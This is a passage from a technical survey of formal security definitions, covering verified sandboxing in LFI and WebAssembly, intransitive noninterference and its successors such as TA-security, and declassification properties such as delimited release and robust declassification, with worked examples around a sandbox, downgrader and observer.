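Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), a recent system for ARM64 processors, gives each sandbox a region of 4 GiB, or 2³² bytes. In simplified form, its checker enforces three rules:

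- No instruction may change register x21, which holds the region's starting address.
- Only one form of instruction may change register x18. It adds the lower 32 bits of some other register to x21.
- Reads and writes must use the address in x18.

The region starts at a multiple of 2³², so any 32-bit number added to that start gives an address inside the region. If the region starts at 5 × 2³² and the program tries to read address 7 × 2³² + 100, the permitted instruction keeps only the 100, and the program reads address 5 × 2³² + 100 instead. This may make the program misbehave, but it cannot reach the host's memory. (The full rules also allow access through the stack pointer, and unmapped memory on both sides of the region stops a program that runs over the edge.)

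*Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (Sotoudeh and Yedidia, 2025) proves that if the registers satisfy an invariant and the next instruction is on the permitted list, then no read, write or execution outside the region succeeds, and either the program stops or the invariant still holds. By induction, the program never leaves its region. Sotoudeh and Yedidia ran all 2³² instruction encodings through the checker and used a solver to test each one it accepted. This took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of LFI's two variants. They found omissions in the written specification but no bugs in the checker, although earlier versions of the checker had wrongly accepted instructions that changed registers in unexpected ways.

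The limit on writes is a property of a single run, in which memory outside the sandbox must stay the same. Secrecy requires comparing two runs. LFI avoids this comparison by enforcing a stricter rule, that no read of memory outside the sandbox may succeed.

### WebAssembly and a machine-checked proof

WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs, which browsers and cloud services use to run untrusted code. A WebAssembly module keeps its data in a "linear memory", a single array of bytes, and the system that runs it checks that every access falls within the array. These checks protect the host and other modules but don't protect one part of a module from another, so a C program that writes past the end of one buffer can still corrupt the next.

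Memory-safe WebAssembly is an extension that divides memory into segments. A program can reach a segment only through a handle, a pointer that carries its own bounds and that the program cannot forge. Esmaeilsabzali, Khalatyan and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS*, modelled this extension in the proof assistant Coq and proved a theorem they call "local handle isolation":

```
Let f be any well-typed function and vs well-typed arguments for it.
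Let the whole memory M consist of two disjoint parts, L and E,
where E is everything reachable from vs.
Then L is unchanged during and after the call f(vs).
```

"Reachable" includes segments f can find by following handles stored in other segments. So the arguments, like the graph in seL4, determine the largest set of places f could write to.

The theorem covers hostile functions as well as faulty ones. In one example, a program stores a number in a new segment, calls an arbitrary function g without passing it the segment's handle, and then checks the number. The researchers prove that the program either finds the number unchanged or stops because of an error inside g. They describe the theorem as a safety property because a monitor watching L could detect a violation in a single run. The theorem limits only writes and does not compare what f would do with different secrets in L.

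The proof concerns the language's definition, but the machine code must enforce the same limits too. In *Blame-aware Recomposition for Secure Compilation Proofs of Low-Level Compartment Isolation*, Schlosser, Thibault and Hrițcu (2026) describe ensuring this as still a major challenge for programs divided into compartments. They proved isolation for a design in which a monitor checks tags attached to the machine's memory. One difficulty was that a compartment could allocate a byte before and after calling another compartment, and the distance between the two addresses could reveal how much memory the other compartment had taken. They solved this by reserving a separate area of memory for each compartment, as with the page numbers in the allocator example.

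### What memory isolation leaves open

A sandboxed program that can only compute is of little use, so the host provides a runtime to carry out requests such as sending a network packet. Sotoudeh and Yedidia assume that LFI's runtime is correct. If it has a bug, the sandboxed program might be able to use it to make an access that the program could not make itself. In *WaVe*, Johnson, Laufer and colleagues make the same point about WebAssembly, whose usual integrity guarantees hold only for code running strictly inside the sandbox.

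Memory isolation also does not prevent denial of service. A program that loops forever satisfies the LFI theorem because every instruction it executes stays within the rules. The theorem about handles allows g to run forever too, or to stop its caller with an error. Under seL4's integrity theorem, S may evict a thread of D waiting at their shared endpoint, because S's authority includes Reset.

The results a sandbox returns can also do harm. *Walma* (2026) describes how a memory bug inside a WebAssembly module can become an attack on the web page that uses the module. The bug corrupts a value in the module's own memory, the module returns that value through a permitted call, and the page inserts it as markup without checking it. Treating such data as trusted is endorsement, whether or not the programmer intended it. In the running example, S could attack D in the same way without writing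 outside its own memory.

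## Intransitive policies: allowing flow only through an intermediary

The policy for the running example is intransitive because it allows flow from S to D and from D to W, but not directly from S to W. The 1982 definition of noninterference is too strict for such policies, and researchers needed several attempts to find a better one.

### The encryption controller

Rushby takes as the standard example a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. It has four components:

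- Red receives messages as plaintext.
- Crypto encrypts the body of each message.
- Bypass passes on the header, which has to stay readable so that the network's switches can interpret it.
- Black puts the header and the encrypted body back together and sends them out.

```
Red ⇝ Crypto ⇝ Black
Red ⇝ Bypass ⇝ Black
```

Everything Black sends comes from Red, but it may reach Black only through Crypto or Bypass. The missing arrow from Red to Black limits how much code must be trusted. *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (Eggert, Schnoor and colleagues, 2013) explains that Red may contain a Trojan horse and Black is not trusted either, while Crypto and Bypass are simple enough to verify. If no other route exists, it is enough to prove that Crypto encrypts all its output and that Bypass lets through only acceptable headers. In the running example, S corresponds to Red,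 D to Crypto and Bypass, and W to Black. The arrows specify only the routes information may take, so what a downgrader should release is left to declassification.

### Why the 1982 purge rejects correct systems

Goguen and Meseguer suggested in 1982 that intransitive policies could describe arrangements like this one. But under their definition, Black must see the same things whether or not Red acts, so the controller could never send a message.

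A machine with two bits of memory, a version of one that Eggert and colleagues use, shows the same failure in the running example. S's action "compute" sets a bit in a buffer that D can see. D's action "release" copies the buffer into a mailbox, and W's action "read" returns the contents of the mailbox. Both bits start at 0.

```
Full trace:             compute    release    read returns 1
Purged trace for W:                release    read returns 0
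```

W learned of S's result only because D released it, but the outputs differ, so the definition rejects the machine.

Adding the arrow S ⇝ W would make the machine pass, but S could then write to the mailbox without going through D. If the arrows stay as they are, Rushby found only one plausible reading of the policy under the 1982 definition, in which D consists of two parts that do not communicate, one that S can influence and one that can influence W. Nothing from S then reaches W, so D is no longer a downgrader.

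An earlier method of verifying such systems avoided the purge. The verifier removed the mechanisms that provided the intended channels and proved that the remaining components were isolated from one another. Rushby reports that this method had a subtle flaw.

### Sources and the intransitive purge

In 1987 Haigh and Young proposed deleting fewer actions. An action by S should disappear from W's purged trace only if no later actions could have carried its effects to W along the arrows of the policy. They described the rule for picking out these actions informally, and Rushby turned it into two recursive functions:

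```
sources(ε, u)      =  {u}
sources(a · α, u)  =  sources(α, u) ∪ {dom(a)}    if dom(a) ⇝ v for some v in sources(α, u)
                   =  sources(α, u)               otherwise

ipurge(ε, u)       =  ε
ipurge(a · α, u)   =  a · ipurge(α, u)            if dom(a) is in sources(a · α, u)
                   =  ipurge(α, u)                otherwise
```

The set sources(α, u) contains u and every domain that could have influenced u during α, either directly or through a chain of later actions. The easiest way to compute it is to start at the end of the trace and work backwards. Suppose I delivers a record, S computes a result and D releases it:

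| End of the trace | Reason | sources for W |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Starting point | {W} |
| release | D ⇝ W | {D, W} |
| compute · release | S ⇝ D | {S, D, W} |
| deliver · compute · release | I ⇝ S | {I, S, D, W} |

Each action's domain is in the set when the computation reaches that action, so the intransitive purge keeps all three. Now let D act before S does:

| End of the trace | Reason | sources for W |
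|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Starting point | {W} |
| compute | S has no arrow to W | {W} |
| release · compute | D ⇝ W | {D, W} |
| deliver · release · compute | I has no arrow to D or W | {D, W} |

Here the intransitive purge keeps only "release". D acted too early to pass on anything about the new record, so W's observations should be the same as if I and S had not acted.

The new definition of security is the 1982 equation with ipurge in place of purge:

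```
output(run(s0, α), a)  =  output(run(s0, ipurge(α, dom(a))), a)
```

The machine with the buffer and the mailbox, which the 1982 purge rejected, satisfies this equation. In a faulty version, "compute" also writes a 1 straight into the mailbox. W's "read" then returns 1 after the trace deliver · release · compute but 0 after "release" alone, so the definition rejects the faulty machine, as the 1982 purge also did.

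D's permission covers only what came before D acted. In an example from *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge* (van der Meyden, 2008), the intransitive purge of compute · release · compute for W is compute · release, so the second result stays hidden until D acts again. Actions by K or N never appear in another domain's purged trace, because no arrows lead out of K or N. The new definition therefore protects W from K, and S from N, as strictly as the old one.

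Rushby proves that purge and ipurge give the same result whenever the policy is transitive. If a chain of arrows leads from one domain to another, a transitive policy also has a direct arrow between them, so looking for chains doesn't change the result. Rushby therefore recommends treating the intransitive definition as the basic one and the 1982 definition as a special case.

### Weak step consistency

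Of the three unwinding conditions, output consistency and local respect work for intransitive policies too, but step consistency is too strong.

In the machine with the buffer and the mailbox, W's view is the mailbox. Two states therefore look alike to W if the mailbox holds 0 in both, even if the buffer holds 0 in one and 1 in the other. After D's "release", the mailbox holds 0 in the first and 1 in the second, so a legitimate release violates step consistency. Adding the buffer to W's view would distinguish the two states but violate local respect, because S writes to the buffer and has no arrow to W.

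Rushby's weaker condition adds a second assumption:

```
Weak step consistency:   if s ≈u t and s ≈dom(a) t,  then step(s, a) ≈u step(t, a)
```

The condition now applies only to pairs of states that look alike to both u and the acting domain. What u sees after an action may therefore depend only on what u and the acting domain could see before it. States with different buffers look different to D, so the condition no longer applies to them when D acts. If "release" also leaked a bit of the host's key by copying it into the mailbox, the condition would still fail, because two states that differed only in that bit would look alike to W and D before the action but different to W afterwards.

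Rushby's unwinding theorem for intransitive policies states that output consistency, weak step consistency and local respect together imply security in the sense of the intransitive purge. Its proof resembles the earlier one but must keep track of more domains:

```
If s ≈v t for every v in sources(α, u), then run(s, α) ≈u run(t, ipurge(α, u)).
```

The proof is again by induction on the length of the trace. Suppose the claim holds for α, and consider a · α. The two starting states look alike to every domain in sources(a · α, u), a set that contains sources(α, u).

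If the intransitive purge keeps a, both runs carry it out. We need the two new states to look alike to every v in sources(α, u):

1. If dom(a) ⇝ v, then dom(a) is in sources(a · α, u). The old states therefore look alike both to v and to dom(a), and weak step consistency applies.
2. If dom(a) has no arrow to v, local respect implies that a changes nothing v can see in either run.

If the intransitive purge deletes a, only the full run executes it. Then dom(a) has no arrow to any domain in sources(α, u), since otherwise the purge would have kept a. By local respect, executing a changes nothing these domains can observe, so the two states remain indistinguishable to them. In both cases, applying the claim for α completes the proof. Rushby also checked the proof with the program EHDM.

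Haigh and Young had published an unwinding theorem that kept ordinary step consistency and changed local respect instead. Rushby argued against it with a system of three registers, all initially 0. One sender's action sets the first register to 1, and another sender's action sets the second to 2. An adder writes their sum into the third, and a reader outputs the third. The policy has arrows from both senders to the adder and from the adder to the reader.

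This system obeys its policy, but the adder's action fails ordinary step consistency if the reader's view is only the third register, because the new value comes from registers outside that view. If the reader's view includes all three registers, it is unclear how the conditions could distinguish this system from an insecure one in which the reader outputs the senders' sum directly. Under Rushby's conditions, the reader's view can remain the third register, and then the secure system passes while the insecure one fails output consistency. Rushby concluded that Haigh and Young's theorem was probably either false or true only of a very small class of systems.

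The weaker condition also simplifies access rules by removing the first of Rushby's two checks on what each domain can observe and alter. For S ⇝ D ⇝ W, that check would let W observe everything S can. The remaining check allows S to write to the buffer that D reads, and D to write to the mailbox that W reads, but it does not allow S to write to anything that W reads.

### Roscoe and Goldsmith's objection

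In *What Is Intransitive Noninterference?* (1999), Roscoe and Goldsmith argued that the intransitive purge permits too much. Once D acts, everything S did earlier stays in W's purged trace, regardless of what D's action was meant to release. The definition would therefore accept a D that is supposed to release only a total but also releases the individual records. They attributed this problem to the limits of purging as a way of defining security.

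Von Oheimb replied in *Information Flow Control Revisited* that their examples contain incorrectly implemented downgraders, and that the fault lies at least partly in those errors rather than in intransitive policies.

The reply seems right for a downgrader that releases the wrong data. An arrow from D to W permits the flow, and someone has to verify D separately, as with Crypto and Bypass. Roscoe and Goldsmith's two alternative definitions also have drawbacks. According to Eggert and colleagues, one amounts to applying the 1982 purge to intransitive policies, so it would reject the machine with the buffer and the mailbox. The other corresponds to a definition that no algorithm can check, even for finite systems.

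### An order that neither downgrader knew

Van der Meyden found a leak that better downgraders would not prevent. In the terms of the running example, suppose that the machine has two sandboxes with separate downgraders:

```
S1 ⇝ D1 ⇝ W
S2 ⇝ D2 ⇝ W
```

Compare two traces that differ only in which sandbox computes first:

```
compute1 · compute2 · release1 · release2
compute2 · compute1 · release1 · release2
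```

The intransitive purge for W keeps all four actions of each trace, because each computation comes before a release by the right downgrader, and it preserves their order. The purged traces therefore differ, so the definition lets W see different things after them.

Van der Meyden describes a machine that exploits this by showing each domain only the intransitive purge of everything that has happened so far, so it satisfies the definition. After these traces, W can tell which sandbox finished first.

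D1 cannot distinguish the two traces, because in both it observes "compute1" followed by its own release. D2 observes only "compute2" and its own release. Even their combined records would not reveal the order, because D1 and D2 have no common clock in this model. But only D1 and D2 have arrows to W, so W has received information that neither of them could have passed on.

A real host could have this flaw if it kept results from both sandboxes in one queue, in the order the sandboxes produced them, and hid each result from W until the right downgrader released it. D1 and D2 could inspect every byte of every result and still miss the leak, because W learns the order from the queue.

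### TA-security

Van der Meyden's solution is to calculate the most that each domain could know if every domain passed on everything it was allowed to have. The function ta, whose name stands for the transmission of information about actions, does this recursively. It adds actions at the end of the trace:

```
ta(ε, u)      =  ε
ta(α · a, u)  =  ta(α, u)                           if dom(a) has no arrow to u
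              =  (ta(α, u), ta(α, dom(a)), a)       if dom(a) ⇝ u
```

If the acting domain has no arrow to u, u gains no information. Otherwise, u's information then consists of what u already had, what the acting domain could know at that moment, and the fact that the acting domain performed action a.

A system is TA-secure if, for every domain u and all traces α and β with ta(α, u) = ta(β, u), every action by u returns the same output after α as after β.

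In the example with two sandboxes, D1 may know only about "compute1" once both have computed, and D2 may know only about "compute2". This is so in either order:

```
X1  =  (ε, ε, compute1)        what D1 may know
X2  =  (ε, ε, compute2)        what D2 may know
```

W may know nothing yet, so its value is still ε. The two releases then add what the downgraders may know:

```
After release1:    ta for W  =  (ε, X1, release1)
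After release2:    ta for W  =  ((ε, X1, release1), X2, release2)
```

The result is the same for both traces, so TA-security requires W to see the same thing after each. The machine with the shared queue does not meet this requirement.

If a single downgrader D serves both sandboxes, D's value depends on which sandbox computes first. It is ((ε, ε, compute1), ε, compute2) if S1 does and ((ε, ε, compute2), ε, compute1) if S2 does. The policy therefore allows information about the order to flow to D, and from D to W.

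Eggert and colleagues show that this treatment of order is the only difference between the two definitions. A system is TA-secure exactly if it satisfies the intransitive-purge definition and also passes a test on pairs of neighbouring actions. If the observer is not a domain that could see the effects of both actions, and no such domain acts from the pair onward, swapping the two actions must not change what the observer sees.

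Van der Meyden (2015) proves that the unwinding conditions Rushby designed for the intransitive purge are sound and complete for TA-security. Soundness means that any system meeting the conditions is TA-secure, so anyone who had used them to verify a system had already ruled out leaks of order. Soundness also explains why Rushby could not prove the conditions complete for the intransitive purge. The machine with the shared queue satisfies that definition but is not TA-secure, so it cannot meet the conditions.

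Eggert and colleagues qualify the completeness result. A TA-secure system may have no suitable relations on its own states. They are certain to exist only if each state also records every action so far, which makes a finite system infinite. If an attempted proof fails, the system might still be secure, and the proof may need states that record some of the past actions.

The same 2015 paper also shows that a system is TA-secure if its access rules are compatible with the policy, and that every TA-secure system can be read as an access-control system. Designers can therefore use access lists to enforce the definition without, in principle, ruling out any secure behaviour.

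Policies can start coarse and become more detailed as a design develops. An engineer might split D into one program that checks formats and another that keeps a log. *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2012) proves that any system satisfying the detailed policy also satisfies the coarse one if every original domain has at least one component in the new design and no new arrow connects components of domains that had no arrow before. This result holds for the 1982 definition, the intransitive purge and TA-security.

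### Information the downgrader has not seen

TA-security lets D pass on anything the policy permits it to know, whether or not D has looked at it. In van der Meyden's example, a downgrader forwards an email attachment without opening it. TA-security accepts this system because the policy allowed the downgrader to read the attachment.

A stricter definition, TO-security, lets a domain pass on only its own history, meaning everything it has done and observed so far. The history of dom(a) replaces ta(α, dom(a)) in the recursion. A downgrader that releases an unopened attachment then violates the definition, because the downgrader's history is the same whatever the attachment contains. A slightly looser variant, ITO-security, also lets a domain pass on what it observes as an immediate result of the action that transmits the information. This variant corresponds to Roscoe and Goldsmith's second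 definition.

The table lists the definitions from strictest to most permissive. Any system that satisfies one definition also satisfies those below it, and the definitions are all equivalent for transitive policies.

| Definition | What W may learn about S when D acts | Checking a finite system |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 purge | Nothing | Polynomial time |
| TO-security | What D has observed | Undecidable |
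| ITO-security | What D has observed, including the result of its own action | Undecidable |
| TA-security | Whatever D may know | Polynomial time |
| Intransitive purge | All of S's earlier actions and their place in the overall order of the purged trace | Polynomial time |

### Checking the definitions automatically

For finite systems, Eggert and colleagues give algorithms that find suitable unwinding relations for the 1982 purge, the intransitive purge and TA-security.

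Their method for the intransitive purge considers one observer and one forbidden domain at a time, for example W and S. It puts each state of the machine in a group of its own, then merges groups in two ways:

1. Whenever an action by S leads from one state to another, the algorithm merges their groups, since W should not notice the step.
2. Whenever two states are in the same group, the algorithm carries out the same action in both and merges the groups of the resulting states. It does this only for actions by domains that S may not influence, so it ignores D, which may legitimately reveal the difference.

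If two states in one group look different to W, the system is insecure. The algorithm then works backwards through its merges and returns two traces that demonstrate the leak. If it finds no such pair of states for any choice of domains, the system is secure.

Eggert and colleagues give a running time for the 1982 purge that is proportional to the product of the numbers of domains, actions and states, apart from a factor that is constant in practice. For the intransitive purge, the number of domains is squared, and for TA-security it is cubed. With the six domains of the running example, these factors are 6, 36 and 216. The best earlier algorithm for the intransitive purge had a bound that grows like 2^(n · 2^d) for n states and d domains, which is 2^640 for ten states and six domains.

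The number of states remains an obstacle because it doubles with every bit of memory in the model, so a model with 40 bits can have about a trillion states. Eggert and colleagues suggest representing sets of states by formulas instead of listing them, but they call the performance of this approach unpredictable.

No algorithm can decide TO-security for every finite system, however much time it has. Eggert and colleagues prove this with the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle that mathematicians know to be undecidable. It gives two lists of words and asks whether some sequence of positions spells the same string from both. For the lists (a, ba) and (ab, a), positions 1 and 2 work, since both lists give "aba". For any such puzzle, the proof constructs a finite machine with four domains:

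```
A ⇝ C      A ⇝ Z      B ⇝ C      C ⇝ Z
```

A spells out a string letter by letter. B secretly chooses one of the two lists and guesses the positions that produce A's string. C sees the positions but not the choice of list, and announces when the string is complete. If all the guesses match the string, the machine then outputs B's choice of list to Z.

Z is allowed to learn the letters from A and the positions from C. If the puzzle has no solution, the letters and positions together determine the list, so Z learns nothing new from the machine. If a solution exists, the same letters and positions fit both lists. Z then learns a choice that C never observed, which violates TO-security. An algorithm that decides TO-security would therefore also decide whether any such puzzle has a solution. The machine has finitely many states, but checking TO-security requires comparing histories of any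 length.

Therefore, no simple set of conditions on single steps can be both sound and complete for TO-security, so checking that a downgrader has observed what it releases is much harder in general than checking that nothing bypasses it. This may matter less for an actual sandbox, since the result concerns all finite systems together and a proof for one particular D may still be easy.

### Free choices and changing policies

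These definitions assume a deterministic machine and a fixed policy. *Intransitive Noninterference in Nondeterministic Systems* (Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Zhang, 2012) extends TA-security to nondeterministic machines, where the definition also has to consider collusion between observers.

Suppose the host picks a random bit and shows it to N. It shows W the same bit if a certain bit of the key is 0, and the opposite bit if it is 1. N and W each see only a random bit, but they can work out the key bit by comparing what they saw. On a deterministic machine, if K's action changes nothing that N sees and nothing that W sees, it cannot change what they see together. Engelhardt and colleagues give several definitions because it also matters whether the colluders share information during the run or only afterwards.

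A policy may also change while the system runs, for example when the host withdraws a sandbox's access to its downgrader. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) compares definitions for such policies. One definition passes the current state to the intransitive purge as an extra argument, because the state determines which arrows exist. If the purge deletes an action, it evaluates the next action as though the deleted one had never changed the state.

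### Nontransitive policies

Some recent work uses the similar word "nontransitive" for a different requirement. Under a nontransitive policy, if S has no arrow to W, nothing from S may reach W by any route, including the one through D that an intransitive policy allows.

*Verifying Type Soundness for Nontransitive Information Flow Security* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a computer that runs downloaded code. The downloaded code may use a component called Service, which may use a protected component called Library. Information may flow both ways between the downloaded code and Service, and between Service and Library, but the downloaded code and Library must not influence each other.

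| Request by the downloaded code | What Service does | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a line to the log | Stores the line in its own file | Yes |
| Print some data | Passes the data to Library for processing | No |
| Look up a key | Returns data from Library | No |

Printing is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which an untrusted program gets a more privileged one to act on its behalf. An intransitive policy would allow all three requests, because Service handles every exchange with Library.

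Zhang's definition compares two runs of a program. For each security level, if the variables whose levels have an arrow to it start with the same values in both runs, and both runs finish, the variables at that level must end with the same values. Zhang enforces this with a type system, a set of rules that a compiler can check before the program runs. The type system records which levels may have influenced each variable, directly or through other variables, and rejects an assignment if any of those levels has no arrow to the variable's own level. Dafny, a verification language, checks the proof that every accepted program satisfies the definition, and the whole development takes 635 lines.

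Under a nontransitive reading of the running example, W's data could depend on D's own settings but not on anything D received from S. This reading suits components that should never influence each other, even through other components, but not a sandbox whose results are supposed to leave through D.

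## Declassification: defining which releases are allowed

A login program has to reveal whether a password is right. If the stored password is "tiger" and someone types "zebra", the program outputs "wrong". It would have output "right" if the stored password had been "zebra", so its public output depends on a secret, which violates noninterference. A program that prints the stored password also violates noninterference, and the definition doesn't distinguish between the two programs.

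Many useful programs need to release some confidential information, which noninterference forbids. In *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, Sabelfeld and Myers mention programs that compute an average from a confidential database and protocols through which customers buy information. An intransitive policy permits such releases but restricts only the route they take, so a definition of declassification has to state which releases are acceptable.

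Most such definitions concern programs rather than whole machines. Each variable is either secret or public, and an attacker can see the public ones. Noninterference then takes this form:

```
If two starting states agree on every public variable,
and the program finishes from both,
then the two final states agree on every public variable.
```

Like nonleakage, this definition compares two starting states instead of deleting actions. To release a value deliberately, a programmer writes declassify(e). This expression has the same value as e, but the program may store the result in a public variable.

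### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort the many definitions by the question each one answers.

| Question | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| What may the program release? | Only the average salary |
| Who controls the release? | Only the owner of the data |
| Where may it happen? | Only in the downgrader D |
| When may it happen? | Only after the customer has paid |

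A program can satisfy one rule and still be unsafe by another. Suppose a shop may log at most four digits of a customer's card number with each purchase. This rule limits what is released but not who controls the release. If an attacker can choose which digits the shop logs, four purchases are enough to collect a 16-digit number.

The next program answers "what" correctly but fails on "where":

```
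if true then public := secret × secret
        else public := declassify(secret × secret)
```

If the policy allows the release of the square, the program reveals no more than it should. However, the marked statement never runs, and the unmarked one releases the square. An auditor who read only the declassify statements would miss the release.

Intransitive policies answer "where" by naming the domains that information must pass through. Other definitions name places in the code.

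Rules often restrict several aspects of a release at once. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) verifies a sealed-bid auction in which bidders learn nothing about competing bids until the server publishes the result ("when"), and then learn only who made the highest bid ("what"). *Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy* (2026) also covers policies in which permission expires and information becomes more secret again, as when a shop has to erase a card number after a purchase.

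### Delimited release

Sabelfeld and Myers's definition, delimited release, addresses "what". It allows a program to reveal only the values of the expressions inside its declassify statements. Let e1, ..., en be these expressions, let e1(s) be the value of e1 in state s, and let final(s) be the state in which the program finishes if it starts in s.

```
For all starting states s and t:
if    s and t agree on every public variable
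and   e1(s) = e1(t), ..., en(s) = en(t),
then  final(s) and final(t) agree on every public variable,
      provided that the program finishes from both.
```

The second condition is the only change from noninterference. If two states differ in the value of a listed expression, the policy allows the observer to learn that difference, so the definition places no requirement on that pair. If they agree on every listed expression, the observer must not be able to tell them apart. For a program without declassify statements, the list is empty and the definition is the same as noninterference.

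Take a program that publishes the average of three salaries:

```
avg := declassify((h1 + h2 + h3) / 3)
```

Any two states with the same average lead to the same public result, so the program is secure. An observer learns the average but cannot detect, for example, that two employees swapped salaries.

Now suppose someone adds two lines to find out the first employee's salary:

```
h2 := h1
h3 := h1
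avg := declassify((h1 + h2 + h3) / 3)
```

The declassify statement has not changed, but it now releases h1. Two starting states show that this program violates the definition:

| | State s | State t |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries at the start | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 2, 4 |
| Listed expression at the start | 3 | 3 |
| Result of the original program | 3 | 3 |
| Result of the altered program | 2 | 3 |

The states agree on the listed expression, so the public results should be equal, but the altered program produces 2 from one state and 3 from the other. The definition rules out this "laundering" because it evaluates the listed expressions in the starting state, before the program can change the variables.

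Sabelfeld and Myers give another example in which a loop makes the leak worse. A shop's program checks whether a customer's electronic wallet holds enough for a purchase, using declassify(wallet ≥ price). If it does, the program deducts the price from the wallet and adds it to a public total. An attacker runs this code with prices of 4, 2 and 1 in turn. If the wallet holds 5, the first purchase succeeds and leaves 1, the second fails, and the third succeeds. The public total is now 5, the amount originally in the wallet.

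Delimited release rejects this program too. If the price starts at 0, the listed expression has the same value for wallets of 5 and 6, since both hold at least 0, but the final public totals are 5 and 6.

Sabelfeld and Myers enforce the definition with a type system whose main restriction is that a program may not change a variable and later use it in a declassify statement. They prove that every program the type system accepts satisfies delimited release. The restriction rules out both attacks, but also some secure programs. It rejects, for example, a program that replaces a secret number with its parity (whether it is odd or even) and then declassifies the result, even though this reveals less than declassifying the original number.

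The definition assumes that the program may release everything on the list, so it cannot express a policy that allows the release of h1 or h2 but not both.

Delimited release also ignores how hard it is to compute a secret from what the program has released. Sabelfeld and Sands consider a program that declassifies the hash of a password, a scrambled version that is hard to reverse. If no two passwords have the same hash, any two states that agree on the hash also agree on the password. The program could then publish the password itself without violating delimited release. Similarly, permission to test any number of guesses against a password is, in principle, permission to reveal it. Measures of leakage in bits address how much a single guess reveals.

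Someone still has to decide whether the list of allowed releases is sensible. If a policy allows the release of the average salary at a company with two employees, each can work out what the other earns. *Assuming You Knew* (2026) gives a release policy for a program that combines confidential responses with random inputs, and notes that whether the policy is reasonable depends on the statistics of those inputs.

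### Robust declassification

The following program satisfies delimited release even if an attacker controls the variable "choice":

```
if choice then public := declassify(h1)
          else public := declassify(h2)
```

Robust declassification, introduced by Zdancewic and Myers, addresses who controls a release. It requires that an attacker who interferes with a program learn no more than one who only watches it. In *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic define this for programs that are partly under an attacker's control. They give each variable an integrity label as well as a secrecy label, and the attacker can change the untrusted variables. The attacker can also insert code at marked holes in the program. This code cannot write to trusted variables or declassify anything itself, so the attacker can learn more than an observer would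 only by misusing a release in the trusted code.

```
For all starting states s and t, and all attacks A and B:
if    the program with A in its holes finishes from both s and t,
      and the two runs look the same to the attacker,
then  the two runs with B in its holes also look the same,
      provided that both finish.
```

*Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026) gives a violation in one line, p := u × s. Here p is public, u is untrusted and s is secret. The table shows the value of p:

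| | s = 0 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker sets u = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker sets u = 1 | 0 | 1 |

The attacker sees the same result for both secrets when u = 0, but different results when u = 1. The attacker therefore gains information by changing u, which robust declassification forbids. Showing this violation takes four runs, because the definition compares two secrets under each of two attacks.

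A trusted program containing "if x then y := declassify(z)" is robust as long as the attacker can change neither x nor z. An attacker who could change x would decide whether the release happens, and one who could change z would decide what it contains. Myers and colleagues turn this into a typing rule that lets a program declassify only trusted data, and only at points where untrusted data has not influenced whether execution gets there. They prove that every program that follows their typing rules is robust.

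Robustness does not limit how much a program releases. A trusted program that publishes every salary is robust because no attacker influences it. The altered salary program is also robust if a trusted programmer wrote the extra lines. A designer who wants to limit both what a program releases and how attackers can influence those releases needs both definitions.

In the running example, S is the attacker's code. It can read the records from I and write to a buffer, and D then executes mailbox := declassify(buffer). The operator expects S to write the total of the records. Consider two possible inputs, the records 2, 3 and the records 3, 2:

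| Code in S | Published for 2, 3 | Published for 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: writes the total | 5 | 5 |
| Hostile: writes the first record | 2 | 3 |

The honest code makes the inputs look the same to W, and the hostile code doesn't, so the system is not robust.

Adding a check to D does not solve the problem. If D publishes only numbers from 0 to 100, the hostile code's output still passes. More generally, if D would publish different things for two buffer contents, hostile code can choose between them based on a bit of the records, whereas code that always writes the same thing reveals nothing. Robustness therefore fails unless D ignores what S wrote. D could robustly release a total that trusted code had computed from the records, but the sandbox is meant to run untrusted code.

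Strict robustness would also rule out the login program, since the user's guess is untrusted and affects what the program reveals. Myers and colleagues therefore add an endorse operation, which marks an untrusted value as trusted. They also define a weaker property, "qualified robustness", that lets attackers influence a release through endorsed values. But if D endorses whatever is in the buffer, the hostile code regains all the influence that robustness had removed.

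### Nonmalleable information flow

*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, by Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, also limits endorsement. Its new condition, transparent endorsement, allows a program to endorse a value only if whoever supplied the value could have read it.

Suppose a login program keeps the user's guess in a secret variable. Hostile code that cannot read the stored password may be able to copy it into that variable, because moving data between secret variables leaks nothing. The program then endorses the guess, compares the password with itself and lets the attacker in. The attack fails if the guess must be stored where the attacker can read it.

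*Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* describes an auction with the same weakness, in which the program endorses a bid from Bob that Bob could not read. Bob might submit "one more than Alice's bid" without learning what Alice bid.

Transparent endorsement is robust declassification with the roles of secrets and attacks exchanged. It forbids secrets from affecting how much control an attacker has over trusted data. The assignment p := u × s violates it if other programs trust p. The columns of its table show that the attacker's choice of u has no effect on p when s = 0 but determines p when s = 1.

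A program that satisfies both conditions has nonmalleable information flow. (In cryptography, a malleable cipher lets someone alter an encrypted message predictably without being able to read it.) The technical report *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) presents a small programming language that provably enforces all three properties. It also states transparent endorsement and nonmalleable information flow as hyperproperties, and exposing a violation of either one requires comparing four runs of the program.

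In practice, a program may declassify or endorse data only if everyone who could have influenced the data can also read it. Suppose the author of the code in S can see whatever reaches W but has no access to I's records.

| Data | Can the author influence it? | Can the author read it? | May D downgrade it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question the author submits openly | Yes | Yes | Yes, by endorsing it |
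| An answer that trusted code computes from the records | No | No | Yes, by declassifying it |
| Output of S after reading the records | Yes | No | No |

D cannot declassify S's output before endorsing it, because the output is untrusted, and cannot endorse it before declassifying it, because it is secret. So the running example, as it stands, cannot satisfy nonmalleable information flow if anything S writes reaches W.

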